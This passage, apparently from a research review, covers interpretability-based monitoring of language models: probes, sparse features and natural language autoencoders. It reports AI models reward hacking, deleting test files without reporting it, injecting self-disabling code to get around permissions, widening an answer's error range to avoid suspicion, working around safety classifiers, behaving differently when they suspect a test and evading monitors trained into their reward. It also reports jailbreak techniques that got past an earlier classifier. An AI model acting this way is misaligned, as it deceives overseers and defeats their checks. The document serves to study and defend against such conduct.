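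0.6 h_1 + 0.8 h_2 > 1

A tree that reads h_1 and h_2 has to approximate this slanted boundary with many small steps, and each step can fit a quirk of the synthetic data. A feature with the direction (0.6, 0.8) already contains their weighted sum, so the tree needs only one split.

Two of Goodfire's results support this explanation. Attention probes on raw activations, which combine many numbers at once, held up better on real messages than tree-based probes on raw activations. And with SAE features as input, an attention probe did worse than a random forest. The SAE was evidently not sufficient by itself, and the best method combined sparse features with trees. A plain logistic regression on raw hidden states might have transferred better than XGBoost, even if it fitted the synthetic messages less closely.

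Names and phone numbers are common on the internet and have fairly clear boundaries, so an SAE will probably have features for them. Harmful intent, by contrast, is a judgement about a request, and Smith's team suspected that it might not be a simple combination of a few concepts. If that is right, the Rakuten result should carry over more readily to other concrete, common things in text, such as account numbers, than to deception.

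Goodfire also tested mislabelled training data by labelling between 1% and 50% of the examples with the wrong type of personal data. SAE probes generally did better than raw ones at every level, even in English. Kantamneni's team had found no average gain from SAE probes under label noise, but they flipped yes-or-no labels and used logistic regression as the baseline, while nearly all of Goodfire's probes in this test were random forests.

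Goodfire's staff don't seem to treat the result as a general rule. *The First Mechanistic Interpretability Frontier Lab* is an interview with Myra Deng, who worked on the Rakuten project, and a colleague, Mark Bissell. According to its notes, SAE features sometimes do worse than raw activations on detection tasks, including those for personal data, hallucination and harmful intent.

### A direction for cheating

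In *Models know when they're reward hacking* (September 2026), Goodfire next tested three of the most capable open models, Kimi K3, GLM 5.2 and Qwen 3.8 Max, on three common benchmarks for AI agents and found reward hacking in 50% to 96% of attempts. Its examples of reward hacking include copying a memorised solution, recognising an evaluation and reasoning about hidden tests. A model can think about hidden tests and still solve the problem honestly, so the high rates may partly reflect a broad definition.

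Goodfire found the signal without an SAE, and its probes read raw activations. It wrote simple synthetic examples of hacking and honest code, then took the difference between the two groups' mean hidden states. It did not need to search a dictionary of features because it knew what it was looking for and could write examples of it.

To find out what the direction represents, Goodfire looked for the internet texts that activated it most, as researchers do with SAE features. One explains that manufacturers may build computers to be fast only in speed tests. Another describes a program that was meant to convert aerial photographs into maps but cheated by hiding information in a faint signal. Neither text is code, which is good evidence that the direction represents more than a coding style. Templeton's team, by contrast, could not interpret any of the directions it had built this way from a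 few examples.

But both texts discuss cheating without anyone in them cheating at the time. The features in the lying game had the same problem. An honest agent that reviews another agent's code and warns that the code games the tests might activate the direction as strongly as the agent that wrote it. A convincing test would need many such honest warnings among the harmless examples.

Goodfire reports that its probes catch cases that language models miss when they read the chain of thought, and that the probes work well on data they weren't trained on. Goodfire sells monitoring, so it has a commercial interest in these claims, but HACKTRACE independently found that a raw probe can detect cheating with high accuracy. Hacking was so common on these benchmarks that any monitor would probably have lower precision in ordinary use.

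Goodfire suggests that engineers could respond to an alarm by pausing the training run while the hack is in progress, or by looking for broken or impossible tasks that reward cheating and repairing them before training continues. Booth reports in *Scientists Have Found a New Way to Control AI's Behavior* that Goodfire has since used probes as training rewards.

### Kimi K3 on Baseten

Goodfire's monitoring of Kimi K3 followed in October 2026 on Baseten, a platform that hosts AI models for other companies. News summaries give two sets of figures. In one, the monitor catches 94% of bad sessions and flags 8.7% of safe ones. In the other, it catches 93% and flags 5.5%.

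One detector with two thresholds could produce both results, because a lower threshold flags more bad sessions and more safe ones. Two versions of the detector or two sets of test sessions could also explain them. If only the threshold differs, the higher one is almost certainly better. Among 10,000 sessions, 100 of them bad, the lower threshold would catch one more bad session and flag about 317 more safe ones.

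The probes probably read raw activations. The September work on the same model used raw activations, and Inc. Russia describes Silico, Goodfire's product for this kind of monitoring, as using small classifiers on a model's internal activations. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, Goodfire's chief executive, Eric Ho, called cases of models getting out of control a turning point for the industry.

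Other companies instead monitor agents' actions. Watcher, which Apollo Research launched in February 2026, checks a coding agent's actions before they run. A fast general filter passes suspicious actions to a more specialised check, which can block them or ask a person for permission. Watcher can stop an agent from deleting files regardless of what the agent's hidden states contain, and it works with products such as Claude Code and Codex, whose activations outsiders cannot read. The software developer Simon Willison prefers detailed network logs to any AI monitor, partly because a model may detect that another is monitoring it and attempt to deceive it. A probe is harder to fool this way because the agent would have to change its internal states as well as its text.

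### Anthropic's two-stage classifiers

Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers++, which Cunningham and colleagues described in January 2026, protect Claude against jailbreaks that seek dangerous information, especially about chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. They are named after a constitution, a written list of rules that Anthropic uses to generate training examples of permitted and forbidden content.

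The first version, from early 2025, used separate language models to check the prompt and the response. It added 23.7% to the cost of running the model and raised refusals on ordinary traffic by 0.38 percentage points. Attackers also found ways around it. They could split a harmful question into harmless-looking fragments, scatter them through a long piece of code and have Claude put the question back together, or they could get Claude to answer in code words. The response then looked harmless to a classifier that read it without the prompt.

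Anthropic built a classifier that reads the response together with the conversation that led to it. This is more robust but takes more compute, so Anthropic first screens every exchange with a linear probe that reads hidden states Claude has already computed. Only suspicious exchanges go on to the larger classifier, and the final decision combines evidence from the probe and the classifier.

A false alarm at the first stage uses a little computing power, and the user never notices it. Engineers can therefore set the probe's threshold low enough to catch nearly all attacks, even if that threshold would produce far too many false alarms for the probe to refuse requests by itself.

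The complete system refuses 0.05% of exchanges in production traffic. Some of those refusals are presumably correct, so the share of harmless exchanges it blocks should be slightly lower. Anthropic cannot measure recall on real traffic, because nobody knows how many attacks went unnoticed, so it relied on hired attackers. In more than 1,700 hours, they found one serious weakness and no universal jailbreak, meaning a single method that works on most forbidden questions. All of these figures come from Anthropic.

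*AI Safety at the Frontier* (2026), a monthly research digest, chose this work and Google DeepMind's paper on probes for Gemini as its papers of the month for January. It emphasised that combining a probe with a classifier can lower both cost and error rate. Google has also deployed probes against misuse in the public versions of Gemini. Neither company needed an SAE for its probes.

OpenAI uses probes as the first layer of its internal monitoring, which covers its training runs and its staff's use of Codex. According to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*, reviewer models then examine the reasoning and tool use, and investigative agents can read the full transcript before a person is called in. OpenAI replayed the Hugging Face incident through this system, which raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents escaped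 their sandbox and more than 30 hours before they reached Hugging Face's systems. A case from September is stronger evidence than this replay of a known incident, because the system flagged a model that had reached the live internet within 15 minutes, during the training run. Either alert could have depended on the reviewer models as much as on the probes.

### Running costs

A two-stage monitor costs, on average,

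C = c_1 + q c_2

per exchange, where c_1 is the cost of the first stage, c_2 the cost of the second and q the share of exchanges that go on to it. Anthropic reports that its system needs 40 times less computing power than running the larger classifier on everything, and puts the total at about 1% of the cost of running Claude. If the probe were free and the second stage cost as much as the original classifier, a saving of 40 times would mean sending on one exchange in 40, or 2.5%. Most of the saving thus comes from how rarely the expensive model runs, and a first stage that flagged 10% of traffic could save at most a factor of ten.

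Rakuten's detector has a different cost structure because the sidecar is an additional language model. The first 12 layers of Llama 3.1 8B contain about 2.6 billion weights, each of which takes roughly one multiplication per token. Encoding the hidden state with the SAE takes

4,096 × 32,768 ≈ 134 million

multiplications, about 5% as many. For a company that already runs a sidecar, SAE features are therefore almost free. Anthropic's probe has no sidecar to pay for. If a monitor of that kind used Rakuten's dictionary, the encoder would account for nearly all of its cost. Even that would be a small fraction of the work a large model does for each token, so cost alone doesn't rule out SAEs.

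Preparing the monitor can be the harder part. Goodfire's *Interpretability Infrastructure at Frontier Scale* describes how the company collected activations from a trillion-parameter model, and cites such models' size, more complex architecture, long reasoning and tool use as difficulties. An SAE needs far more of these activations than a probe does. With hidden states of 8,192 numbers at two bytes each, a billion tokens for training an SAE would fill about 16 terabytes, while a million tokens for a probe would fill about 16 gigabytes. The company also has to train a new SAE for each new model, or at least check that the old one still works.

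The table compares the three commercial systems. The figures for Rakuten come from Goodfire, which sold the detector, and those for Claude come from Anthropic, which sells the model. The figures for Kimi K3 come from the news summaries.

| | Rakuten's agent | Kimi K3 on Baseten | Constitutional Classifiers++ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target | Personal data | Bad sessions | Jailbreaks for dangerous information |
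| Input | SAE features of a second model | Probably raw activations | Raw activations, then text |
| Error rates | F1 of 96% | 94% caught and 8.7% of safe sessions flagged, or 93% and 5.5% | 0.05% of ordinary traffic refused |
| Cost | 10 to 500 times less than a language-model judge | – | 40 times less than the larger classifier alone |
| Action | Removes the data | Flags the session | Escalates, then refuses |

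Even the stricter setting for Kimi K3 flags safe sessions 110 times as often as Anthropic's system refuses ordinary exchanges. This difference doesn't mean the Kimi K3 probe is worse, because Anthropic's figure is measured after the second stage. Goodfire notes that Anthropic's recent investigation of cybersecurity incidents covered 481 million transcripts. A monitor that flagged 5.5% of that many safe sessions would still produce more than 26 million false alarms, so another model would have to check its alarms before they reached a person.

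## Feature readouts in Anthropic's pre-release audits

Linear probes have matched or beaten sparse features in most tests so far, but the people running those tests already knew what to look for and could supply examples of it. Nobody can train a probe for a danger they haven't thought of. With an SAE, a reviewer can look at whatever features are active and may find a state that nobody expected, as Templeton and colleagues did with the feature for inner conflict. The chance of finding such states is the strongest argument left for sparse features, and Anthropic's audits of its own models are the best place to check it.

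### A model with a hidden objective

In 2025, Marks and colleagues set up an auditing game in which teams searched a model for an objective that its trainers had hidden. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes how the trainers made the model. They first trained a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 on invented documents about a University of Oxford study. The fictional study lists 52 biases of reward models, which score a language model's answers during training. For example, reward models supposedly give higher scores to recipes with chocolate and lower scores to advice to see a doctor. The trainers then taught Haiku to act on 47 of these biases and to conceal that it was doing so. An auditor wins only by discovering the reason behind the odd behaviour.

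SAEs helped auditors win mainly by leading them to the training data. AI agents playing the auditor succeeded with an SAE trained on the same data as the model, but failed with one whose training data left out the Oxford documents. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues worry that the successful SAE was in effect a complicated search engine for incriminating text.

They ran the game again with Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the auditor and an SAE trained only on generic text. This SAE did not reliably raise the win rate in any version of the game. The auditors found features for single quirks, such as chocolate in recipes, but none for the idea that reward models have biases. A secret aim may simply be too rare in an SAE's training text to get a feature of its own. (The 43-feature analysis of a similar Llama model avoided this problem only because the researcher already knew the aim and had labelled pairs.)

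### Suppressing test awareness in Claude Sonnet 4.5

A model that suspects it is being tested may behave better than it would in real use. Claude Sonnet 4.5 often voiced this suspicion, so Anthropic wanted to know how much the model's good behaviour depended on it.

Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 system card*, the company's report on the new model, describes a search for SAE features that became more active on tests of misconduct over the course of training. The researchers found four, labelled "fake or suspicious content", "fictional content and entities", "machine-generated text" and "rationalism and AI safety". None of these labels is about being tested, so searching the labels for "test" or "evaluation" would probably have missed all four.

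The team added six more features and four directions made by subtracting the hidden states of paired prompts, such as "The following is a fictional scenario" and "The following is a real scenario". They then suppressed each of the 14 directions at every token.

| Test | Sonnet 4.5 mentions a test | Misaligned actions, unaltered | Misaligned actions, one direction suppressed | Misaligned actions, older Sonnet 4 |
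|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented chances for misconduct, 100 prompts | Over 80% | 0% | At most 8–9% | About 11% |
| Sabotage of research, 50 prompts | 100% | 0% | At most a few percent | Over 40% |
| Financial crimes | 10% | 0% | 0% | – |

On the first test, suppressing any of the 14 directions made Sonnet mention testing less often. Suppressing ten random features had a smaller effect and never produced a misaligned action, so disturbing the model doesn't by itself explain the 8–9%. But most directions gave rates between 0% and 5%, and in the second test a few percent means one or a few responses. Anthropic also couldn't rule out that some directions mix awareness of a test with ethical behaviour. Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it’s being tested* says the results don't suggest a secretly misaligned model, since Sonnet 4.5 remained at least as aligned as earlier Claude models.

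In one scenario, the unmodified Sonnet refused to delete incriminating files and never mentioned a test. With a "testing" direction suppressed, the model deleted them. This suggests that unspoken awareness of being tested had influenced the refusal, though the altered model also skipped its usual deliberation and may have been reasoning worse.

The team derived that direction from two short prompts, not from the SAE. The SAE helped them see what had changed in training, but once they had the idea of test awareness, they could build a tool for studying it without the SAE. In longer simulated conversations, too, suppressing either the "fake or suspicious content" feature or the direction for fictional scenarios increased several kinds of bad behaviour.

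### Flagging the training transcripts of Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic used features on a larger scale for Claude Mythos Preview, a 2026 model. An automated pipeline wrote contrasting examples for a list of concepts, including reward hacking, deception, test awareness and distress, and used them to pick matching features. Researchers added features they had noticed while reading transcripts. They regularly sampled transcripts from the later stages of training and flagged any in which a feature's highest activation reached the 99th percentile of a calibration set. Claude then grouped the flagged transcripts. It removed groups where the feature was active for an uninteresting reason, such as a deceptive character in a story, and people read the most worrying of the remaining groups.

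Much of this work detects concepts already on a list rather than discovering new ones. The contrasting examples could have been used to train probes instead, but Anthropic doesn't report comparing the two methods. It also doesn't report the number of features or the share of flagged transcripts that contained a real problem. If there were 50 independent features, about 40% of ordinary transcripts would be flagged by at least one.

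The pipeline still found informative cases, including one in which a "strategic manipulation" feature was active while Mythos Preview searched the file system for the criteria that would determine its score. In another case, the model had to delete some files but had no deletion tool because of a bug in the task, so it emptied them. A feature for guilt and shame over moral wrongdoing was active as it considered this. The result was valid, so a check of the result alone would have passed it. Anthropic was concerned that rewarding such episodes could teach the model to ignore restrictions that it represents as moral.

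The most serious findings came from two internal coding sessions at Anthropic, both with earlier versions of Mythos Preview. In one, the model got around a lack of permissions by injecting code into a configuration file, and it designed the code to disable itself afterwards. It wrote a comment saying that this would keep later file comparisons clean. Features for strategic manipulation and for concealed or deceptive actions were active, which made that explanation less credible.

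In the other session, the model ran an overly broad search and accidentally saw an answer it was not supposed to see. No worrying features were active when it wrote the search, but features for cheating and for having privileged information became active once the answer appeared. The model submitted the leaked figure and widened the error range to avoid suspicion. The features added less here because the model wrote in its reasoning that the range should look "tight but not implausibly tight", which anyone reading the text could have caught.

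Steering showed that amplifying one of these features can reduce the behaviour it accompanies. When Mythos Preview searched a computer's memory for login credentials, a feature for unsafe and risky code was active. Suppressing the feature stopped the search because the model no longer considered the idea. Amplifying it also reduced the searching, because the model called the task unsafe and refused. Anthropic suspects that the feature represents both the dangerous act and disapproval of it. A high reading can therefore mean that the model is about to do something dangerous or about to refuse, and a monitor would have to distinguish the two cases.

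The SAE also missed signs that Mythos Preview was thinking about a grader. Told to make failing tests pass without modifying the test files, the model deleted one and didn't mention this in its report. A feature for knowingly breaking rules was active, but only a different tool found signs of thinking about a grader, at about 10% of the tokens. Anthropic suspects that the SAE was too small to have learned a feature for such thinking, and did not test whether the thinking influenced what the model did.

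### Describing a hidden state in sentences

The other tool was an early form of the natural language autoencoder (NLA), which Fraser-Taliente and colleagues presented in May 2026. Kantamneni, whose comparison on 113 datasets had gone against SAEs, was one of the lead researchers. An NLA compresses a hidden state into text instead of a list of features. It consists of two modified copies of the language model:

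z = V(h)

h_hat = R(z)

The verbalizer V receives a single hidden state h and writes a description z of a few short paragraphs. The reconstructor R sees only the description and tries to rebuild the hidden state. Training minimises the average of

‖h − R(V(h))‖²

so the verbalizer earns a higher reward when its text lets the reconstructor get closer to the original.

This formula doesn't require the text to be readable or true. In early experiments, the text in some runs became garbled while the reconstruction kept improving. The team therefore first trained both copies on summaries written by Claude Opus 4.5. This taught the verbalizer to write ordinary prose. At that stage the reconstructions explained 30% to 40% of the variance in the hidden states, and further training raised this to between 60% and 80%. Translating the descriptions into French or shuffling their points reduced the figure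 only slightly, so the reconstructor seems to use the text's meaning rather than a code hidden in its wording.

The researchers also tested the descriptions by changing them. Claude Opus 4.6 was about to finish a couplet with "rabbit", and the description mentioned rabbits before the line began. They rewrote the description to be about a mouse, ran both versions through the reconstructor and added the difference between the outputs to Opus's hidden state. Opus then often rhymed with "mouse" or "house", though steering worked only about half the time.

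### Test awareness that Claude didn't mention

To measure hidden test awareness, the team took 50 random tokens from each of Opus 4.6's responses and had a language model grade the description for each token. If any description indicated that Opus thought it was in a test, the transcript counted as aware. By this measure, awareness exceeded 5% on 10 of 16 evaluations, and on seven of those ten Opus never mentioned a test. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports rates of 16% for one of them, a test of destructive actions while coding, and 26% for another, the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified.

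The 5% line comes from a small control, in which two of 50 transcripts from Anthropic's internal use of Claude Code, its coding agent, were flagged. Both were about designing evaluations. With so few transcripts, the true rate could be anywhere from under 1% to about 14%, so an evaluation at 6% or 7% may not differ from normal use. The 26% is more convincing, especially as the rate in ordinary claude.ai conversations was below 1%. Small grading errors also add up, because a hit on any of 50 tokens is enough to flag a transcript. If the grader were wrong on 0.1% of descriptions, independently, about 5% of transcripts would be flagged by mistake.

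Nobody can directly check whether Opus believed it was being tested, so the researchers tried to change that belief. Steering towards test awareness raised the measured rate on all six evaluations where they tried it, and steering away lowered the rate. Making prompts more realistic lowered the rate or left it the same on 11 evaluations, though some of the changes were within the noise. The measure therefore changes in the expected direction, but its absolute values mean little. On a blackmail test, it detected test awareness less often than Opus openly expressed it. Even descriptions of tokens right next to the open statements sometimes did not mention this awareness.

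For Mythos Preview, Anthropic applied the verbalizer at the marker at the start of each model turn. It found awareness of being tested in 7.6% of turns in simulated audits, mostly unspoken, and in 7 of about 2,700 turns of internal coding work. A probe made from contrasting prompts was noisy, and its results agreed only weakly with the verbalizer's. Suppressing directions related to test awareness moderately increased misaligned behaviour in an early version of the model, mainly cooperation with misuse. The rate of misaligned behaviour stayed below that of unaltered Opus 4.6, and no transcript scored above 4 out of 10 for deception.

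### Winning the game, with invented details

In the auditing game, agents with an NLA but no access to the training data found the hidden objective in 12% to 15% of runs. Agents without an NLA found it in less than 3%, even with other interpretability tools. Some of the NLA's descriptions named the Oxford study. The NLA had been trained only on generic text, but it started as a copy of the altered Haiku, so its weights already held some knowledge of the study.

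This is evidence of discovery, but at least 85% of the runs failed. The choice of layer also mattered. NLAs for a later layer produced text about individual quirks but never about the idea of reward-model bias. When agents could search only the text from the first stage of training, which contained the fictional study, plain text search worked well and the NLA added nothing. The NLA raised the win rate of agents that could search all the training data, perhaps because those agents mostly looked at the later stages.

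NLA descriptions also sometimes contain invented details. One description of the rabbit couplet quoted the phrase "Wearing my white jacket", which appears nowhere in the prompt. Such an error is easy to catch by reading the prompt, but the prompt can't show whether a claim about the model's thinking is invented. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that claims about the general theme were more reliable than specific details, and that claims repeated at several neighbouring tokens were more likely to be true. These findings come from claims about the text, so they may not hold for claims about what the model is thinking.

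In one case, the team used the two methods together. A user gave Opus 4.6 a sum with the answer 491 and asked it to use a tool, which researchers had rigged to return 492. Opus reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. The descriptions referred to deception only at the answer, and the team took this as a sign that Opus had noticed the mismatch rather than planned to deceive. The team then used SAE features for numbers ending in 91 to confirm that Opus had worked out the sum before calling the tool. An alarm on the word "deception" would have gone off here, and it is debatable whether that would be a false alarm, because Opus had instructions to report results accurately.

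### Feature lists and written descriptions

A text description of a hidden state is much easier to read than a feature list, since a reviewer doesn't have to work out what each feature means from examples. It can also express a connection, such as "the grader will check this", that may have no feature of its own. But each description takes about 500 tokens. For a model with 8 billion weights, generating those tokens requires roughly 4 trillion multiplications, about 15,000 times as many as encoding the state with a dictionary of 65,536 features.

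| | SAE features | NLA description |
|---|---|---|
| Form | Short labels with activation strengths | A few paragraphs of text |
| Concepts it can show | Those that have a feature | Those the verbalizer can put into words |
| Multiplications per token read, 8B model | About 268 million | About 4 trillion |
| Common cause of false alarms | Stories or discussions about the concept | Invented details |

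Describing every token of a 1,000-token answer would mean generating 500,000 tokens. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider it impractical to read every token of a transcript longer than about 10,000 tokens.

Nobody has measured the false-positive rates of the two methods on the same traffic. In one coding session, a safety classifier stopped Mythos Preview from putting a dangerous permission into a script, so the model left a place where the user could add it later. Features for secrecy and evasion were active, but the descriptions presented the workaround as legitimate. The features correctly showed that the model was getting around a check, but not that it thought this was wrong, so a monitor for bad intentions using them might have raised a false alarm.

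### From audits to runtime monitoring

An audit can succeed with a feature that is too unreliable for runtime monitoring. Suppose a feature catches only 5% of the transcripts in which a model hides a mistake, and a training run contains 100 such transcripts. If the misses are independent, the chance of catching at least one is over 99%, and one may be enough for researchers to find the cause and fix it. A runtime monitor using the same feature would miss 95% of the cases. False alarms are also less of a problem in an audit, because researchers can read 20 transcripts to find one problem. A monitor that blocked answers at that precision would interrupt 19 harmless conversations for every harmful one.

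The need for runtime monitors is growing. When Anthropic instructed models to complete a secret side task while a language model monitored their reasoning, Mythos Preview succeeded undetected in about 4% to 5% of cases at high reasoning budgets, more than any earlier model tested. Its reasoning stayed on the main task and didn't mention the secret one. A readout of hidden states could help most in such cases, but the results don't include a test of SAE features on these runs.

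Later models have made the problem harder. In June 2026, Anthropic reported interpretability evidence that Mythos 5 was aware its reckless actions were transgressive while taking them, and that it didn't always voice its thoughts about tests and grading. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5.1 describes the model as among the most capable Anthropic had tested at controlling what its reasoning text contains. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Mythos 5.2 voiced suspicion that it was being tested more often than other recent Claude models did. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8’s system card*, an outside critique, argues that Anthropic underestimates test awareness and relies too much on evaluators from the same model family. The second criticism also applies to NLAs, because the verbalizer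 is a copy of the model it describes and another Claude model often grades its text.

Anthropic used SAE features on samples of training transcripts and on selected records of internal use, and it plans to use NLAs in further pre-release audits. It doesn't report running either on live customer traffic. The readout it reports using in deployment is the probe on raw activations that screens for jailbreaks. For Mythos 5.1, Anthropic monitored internal use and found the model working around safety classifiers or launching helper agents without permission checks in fewer than 0.01% of completions, but it doesn't attribute these findings to features or NLAs.

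## Training a model against its own monitor

Anthropic's auditors use readouts of hidden states to find problems, which a developer will then want to train away. The obvious shortcut is to add the monitor's score to the training reward, but the model may then learn to avoid triggering the monitor instead of avoiding the behaviour. Researchers have shown that both inputs and models can be optimised to evade internal monitors. Nearly all the evidence on this kind of training comes from probes on raw activations. SAE features were used only in some experiments on image models and in one side analysis, so the implications for feature monitors are largely inference.

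### Three reasons an alarm goes quiet

Suppose a coding model that cheats on its tests sets off a deception monitor less and less as training goes on. The model may have stopped cheating. It may still cheat but now represent deception along a direction the monitor does not read. Or it may still cheat but no longer represent cheating as deceptive.

The developers could partly separate these cases by saving some transcripts of cheating and some of unrelated lies before training, then running the same texts through the trained model.

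| What changed | Cheating in new responses | Old monitor on saved cheating | Old monitor on other saved lies |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model stopped cheating | Rare | Active | Active |
| The representation of deception moved | Common | Quiet | Quiet |
| Cheating no longer counts as deception | Common | Quiet | Active |

Real cases can be a mixture of these three. Training a new probe on labelled cheating would not show which of them apply, because the probe could learn to recognise the act itself and would probably work in all three.

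### Observation, selection and penalties

If r is the reward for the task and s is the monitor's score, a penalty changes the reward to

r' = r − λs

When a developer only observes the monitor's scores, λ is zero and a response earns no extra reward for fooling the monitor, though other training may still change the hidden states. When λ is above zero, training favours the successful responses with the lowest monitor scores, whether they are honest or just undetected.

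Choosing between finished models by their alarm counts brings back some of this pressure. Suppose a company trains ten versions of a model, and each hides a mistake in 2% of its tasks. The monitor catches 90% of these mistakes in one version, raising alarms on 1.8% of tasks, but only 40% in another, raising alarms on 0.8%. If the company releases the version with the fewest alarms, it will pick one in which the monitor misses most of the hidden mistakes.

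A single choice among ten applies much less pressure than a training run that scores 100,000 responses, but the pressure adds up if the company keeps adjusting its data and choosing again until the alarms stop. *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (Fel, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) lists a similar practice, adjusting rewards or settings after seeing hacks, among the existing threats to monitoring. A second monitor that is not used in these decisions would give a less biased reading.

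### Penalties for overwriting the tests

In *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) tested such penalties on Qwen3-4B, a small open model. They used reinforcement learning, which makes higher-reward responses more likely. The model had to solve programming problems, and the prompt named the function that would check its solution. If the model defined a function with that name, its version replaced the real one. Code that compiled earned a reward of 0.5, and passing the tests earned another 3, even if the model had written the tests itself. Without a monitor, the model learned to cheat in all ten training runs.

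The team then subtracted 3 from the reward whenever a probe they had trained on other kinds of deception flagged a response. The models still learned to cheat in most runs, and they ended up slightly worse at honest programming than before training.

The probe's error rates explain much of this. If the probe catches a share R of cheats and wrongly flags a share F of honest attempts, and 35% of honest attempts succeed, the average rewards are

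cheating: 3.5 − 3R

honest attempt: 0.5 + 0.35 × 3 − 3F

With F at 10%, an honest attempt earns a reward of 1.25, and cheating earns more unless the probe catches at least 75% of cheats. This probe caught 51% on held-out examples, which puts the reward for cheating at 1.97, so the model could gain by cheating without evading the probe.

The order of events in training fits this. The model first learned cheats that the probe already missed. Only after cheating had become common did the hidden states change, so that the same text scored lower than it would have in the original model. Wong and colleagues measure this change as

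drift = (score from the trained model's hidden states) − (score from the original model's)

on a scale where scores run from 0 to 1. The average drift was −0.24. It was largest at layer 22, which the probe read, and smaller at layer 18. There was none at layer 9, and scores at layers 27 and 35 rose slightly, so a monitor at another layer might have kept working.

Stronger penalties suppressed more cheating but caused more drift. When the team doubled the penalty and made it proportional to the probe's score, 40% of the runs collapsed into useless answers, such as a program that only prints "Hello, world!". Discarding flagged responses instead of penalising them caused no drift, but the model could still learn cheats the probe missed. Even when the team used perfect labels to discard the successful cheats, the model still cheated in four out of ten runs, because the training data still contained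 failed attempts to cheat and correct solutions that also replaced the tests.

A preliminary version of this benchmark, posted by the team in December 2025, had made probe penalties look much better. In three runs, the penalty removed almost all cheating, but the team had trained that probe on examples of the same cheat. Wong and colleagues later tried a similar probe, which caused no drift in repeats of the three runs that had supplied its examples. In seven new runs, which differed mainly in the order of the problems, it still suppressed cheating, but the drift was −0.32. A developer would have seen a well-behaved model and might not have noticed that the monitor was degrading.

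The team got better results in a medical chat task, where the unwanted behaviour was agreeing with a patient's wrong diagnosis. A more sensitive threshold, easier questions and discarding reduced the rate of this behaviour to that of a model trained without the faulty reward. But at that threshold, the probe wrongly flagged 48% of harmless examples in a separate test. That error rate may be tolerable for filtering training data, but not for deciding when to interrupt users.

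### A moved representation or a changed view of cheating

Taufeeque and colleagues had earlier trained models against deception probes in the Obfuscation Atlas. In a comment, a researcher from that team disputed that Wong's model was learning to fool the probe. The researcher argued that training on successful cheats teaches a model that cheating is acceptable, so a deception probe has less to detect.

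To test this, the commenter ran a fixed set of cheating transcripts through several versions of the model and gave each a 20-point quiz on whether it endorsed overriding the tests.

| Version of Qwen3-4B | Change in probe score at layer 22 | Quiz score for endorsing the cheat |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | – | 6 |
| Rewarded for cheating, no probe | −0.17 | 10 |
| Rewarded for cheating, with probe penalty | −0.25 | 14 |
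| Fine-tuned on the penalised model's responses | −0.27 | 12 |
| Fine-tuned on sneaky cheats written by the original model | −0.13 | 10 |

About two-thirds of the drop therefore appeared without any probe in training, and copying the cheats was enough to produce the full drop. This is good evidence that a monitor can get worse without anyone training against it. The quiz is weaker evidence about beliefs, because a rise from 6 to 10 could easily be chance, and a model trained to write cheats may endorse them only because that fits the text it has learned to produce.

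The commenter also suggested that the drift was largest at layer 22, the monitored layer, because the deception signal had been clearest there to begin with. Wong's programming experiments can't test this explanation, because the monitored layer was also the one with the clearest signal. Penalising a probe at a different layer would test it by showing whether the drift follows the probe.

Other runs are hard to explain by changed beliefs alone. In one, a very sensitive probe flagged about 60% of responses at the start, all of them wrongly, and the model never learned to cheat. The flagged share still fell to nearly zero, with a drift of about −0.2. The model had no successful cheats to learn from, so the penalty itself must have moved the hidden states. The drift made the monitor more accurate by removing false alarms.

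Both processes probably contribute, and they need different fixes. If the representation has moved, retraining the probe may be enough. If the model no longer treats cheating as deceptive, the developer needs a monitor that detects test replacement itself, because even a better deception probe would miss it.

### Rewards from a frozen copy

Goodfire's *Features as Rewards* (2026) describes a way to use probes in training without rewarding changes to the hidden states. The model being trained, Gemma 3 12B, writes a response. A frozen copy of the original model reads the response, and the probes score the copy's hidden states, so the trained model can raise its reward only by writing different text. Despite the title, the probes read activations directly, without an SAE.

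Goodfire wanted Gemma to invent fewer facts. Gemini 2.5, with web search, labelled claims in Gemma's answers as true or false, and Goodfire trained probes on those labels. Some probes found doubtful claims, and others graded Gemma's attempts to correct or retract them. Those grades were the reward in Gemma's training. About 360 training steps cost roughly $2,500, which would have paid for three to five steps with Gemini as the judge.

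On 999 test prompts, the complete system produced 58% fewer invented facts, but most of the reduction came from running the probes while the model generated text. About 35 percentage points came from the effect of inserted corrections on the text that followed, and 12.5 came from the corrections themselves. The change in the model's own behavior accounted for about 10.

The probes worked as well on the trained model's hidden states as on the original's. Goodfire took this as a sign that changing behaviour is easier than changing representations. The result is encouraging, but it was a weak test because the reward did not favour changes to the hidden states and the model's own behaviour changed only modestly.

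### Whether the old probe still worked

In November 2026, Fel and colleagues, also at Goodfire, compared the frozen copy with riskier designs. They trained Qwen3.5-9B to build an arithmetic expression that equaled a target number. The prompt gave a range for the target, and a file the model was told not to open contained the exact number. Ordinary training raised the share of attempts that opened the file from about 15% to 100% within ten updates.

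A penalty based on a probe, or on a direction computed from examples of cheating, nearly eliminated the cheating, and the model solved 96% to 98% of the puzzles without the file. This figure somewhat overstates the model's ability, because the target was always the lowest number in the range and the model could learn that pattern instead of solving the puzzles. A penalty along a random direction had no effect, so the result depended on what the penalty measured. Discarding the attempts in which the model opened the file worked in only one of three runs.

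Training on the number puzzle also changed how the model behaved on chess puzzles, which it had not trained on. The original model opened a forbidden solution file in 30% of games. It did so in 99% of games after ordinary training, and in at most 0.4% after training with the penalties.

The team then checked the original probes, in this experiment and in a second one that penalised harmful answers from Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B. It compared two ways of training on a probe's score. The first uses the score as a reward, which only makes some responses more likely than others. The second follows the gradient through the probe, which directly adjusts the weights so that the same text produces a lower score.

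| Task and measure | Probe before training | After use as a reward | After training through the probe | New probe after training through the old one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forbidden file, balanced accuracy | 0.98 | 0.87–0.90 | 0.57 | 0.97–0.98 |
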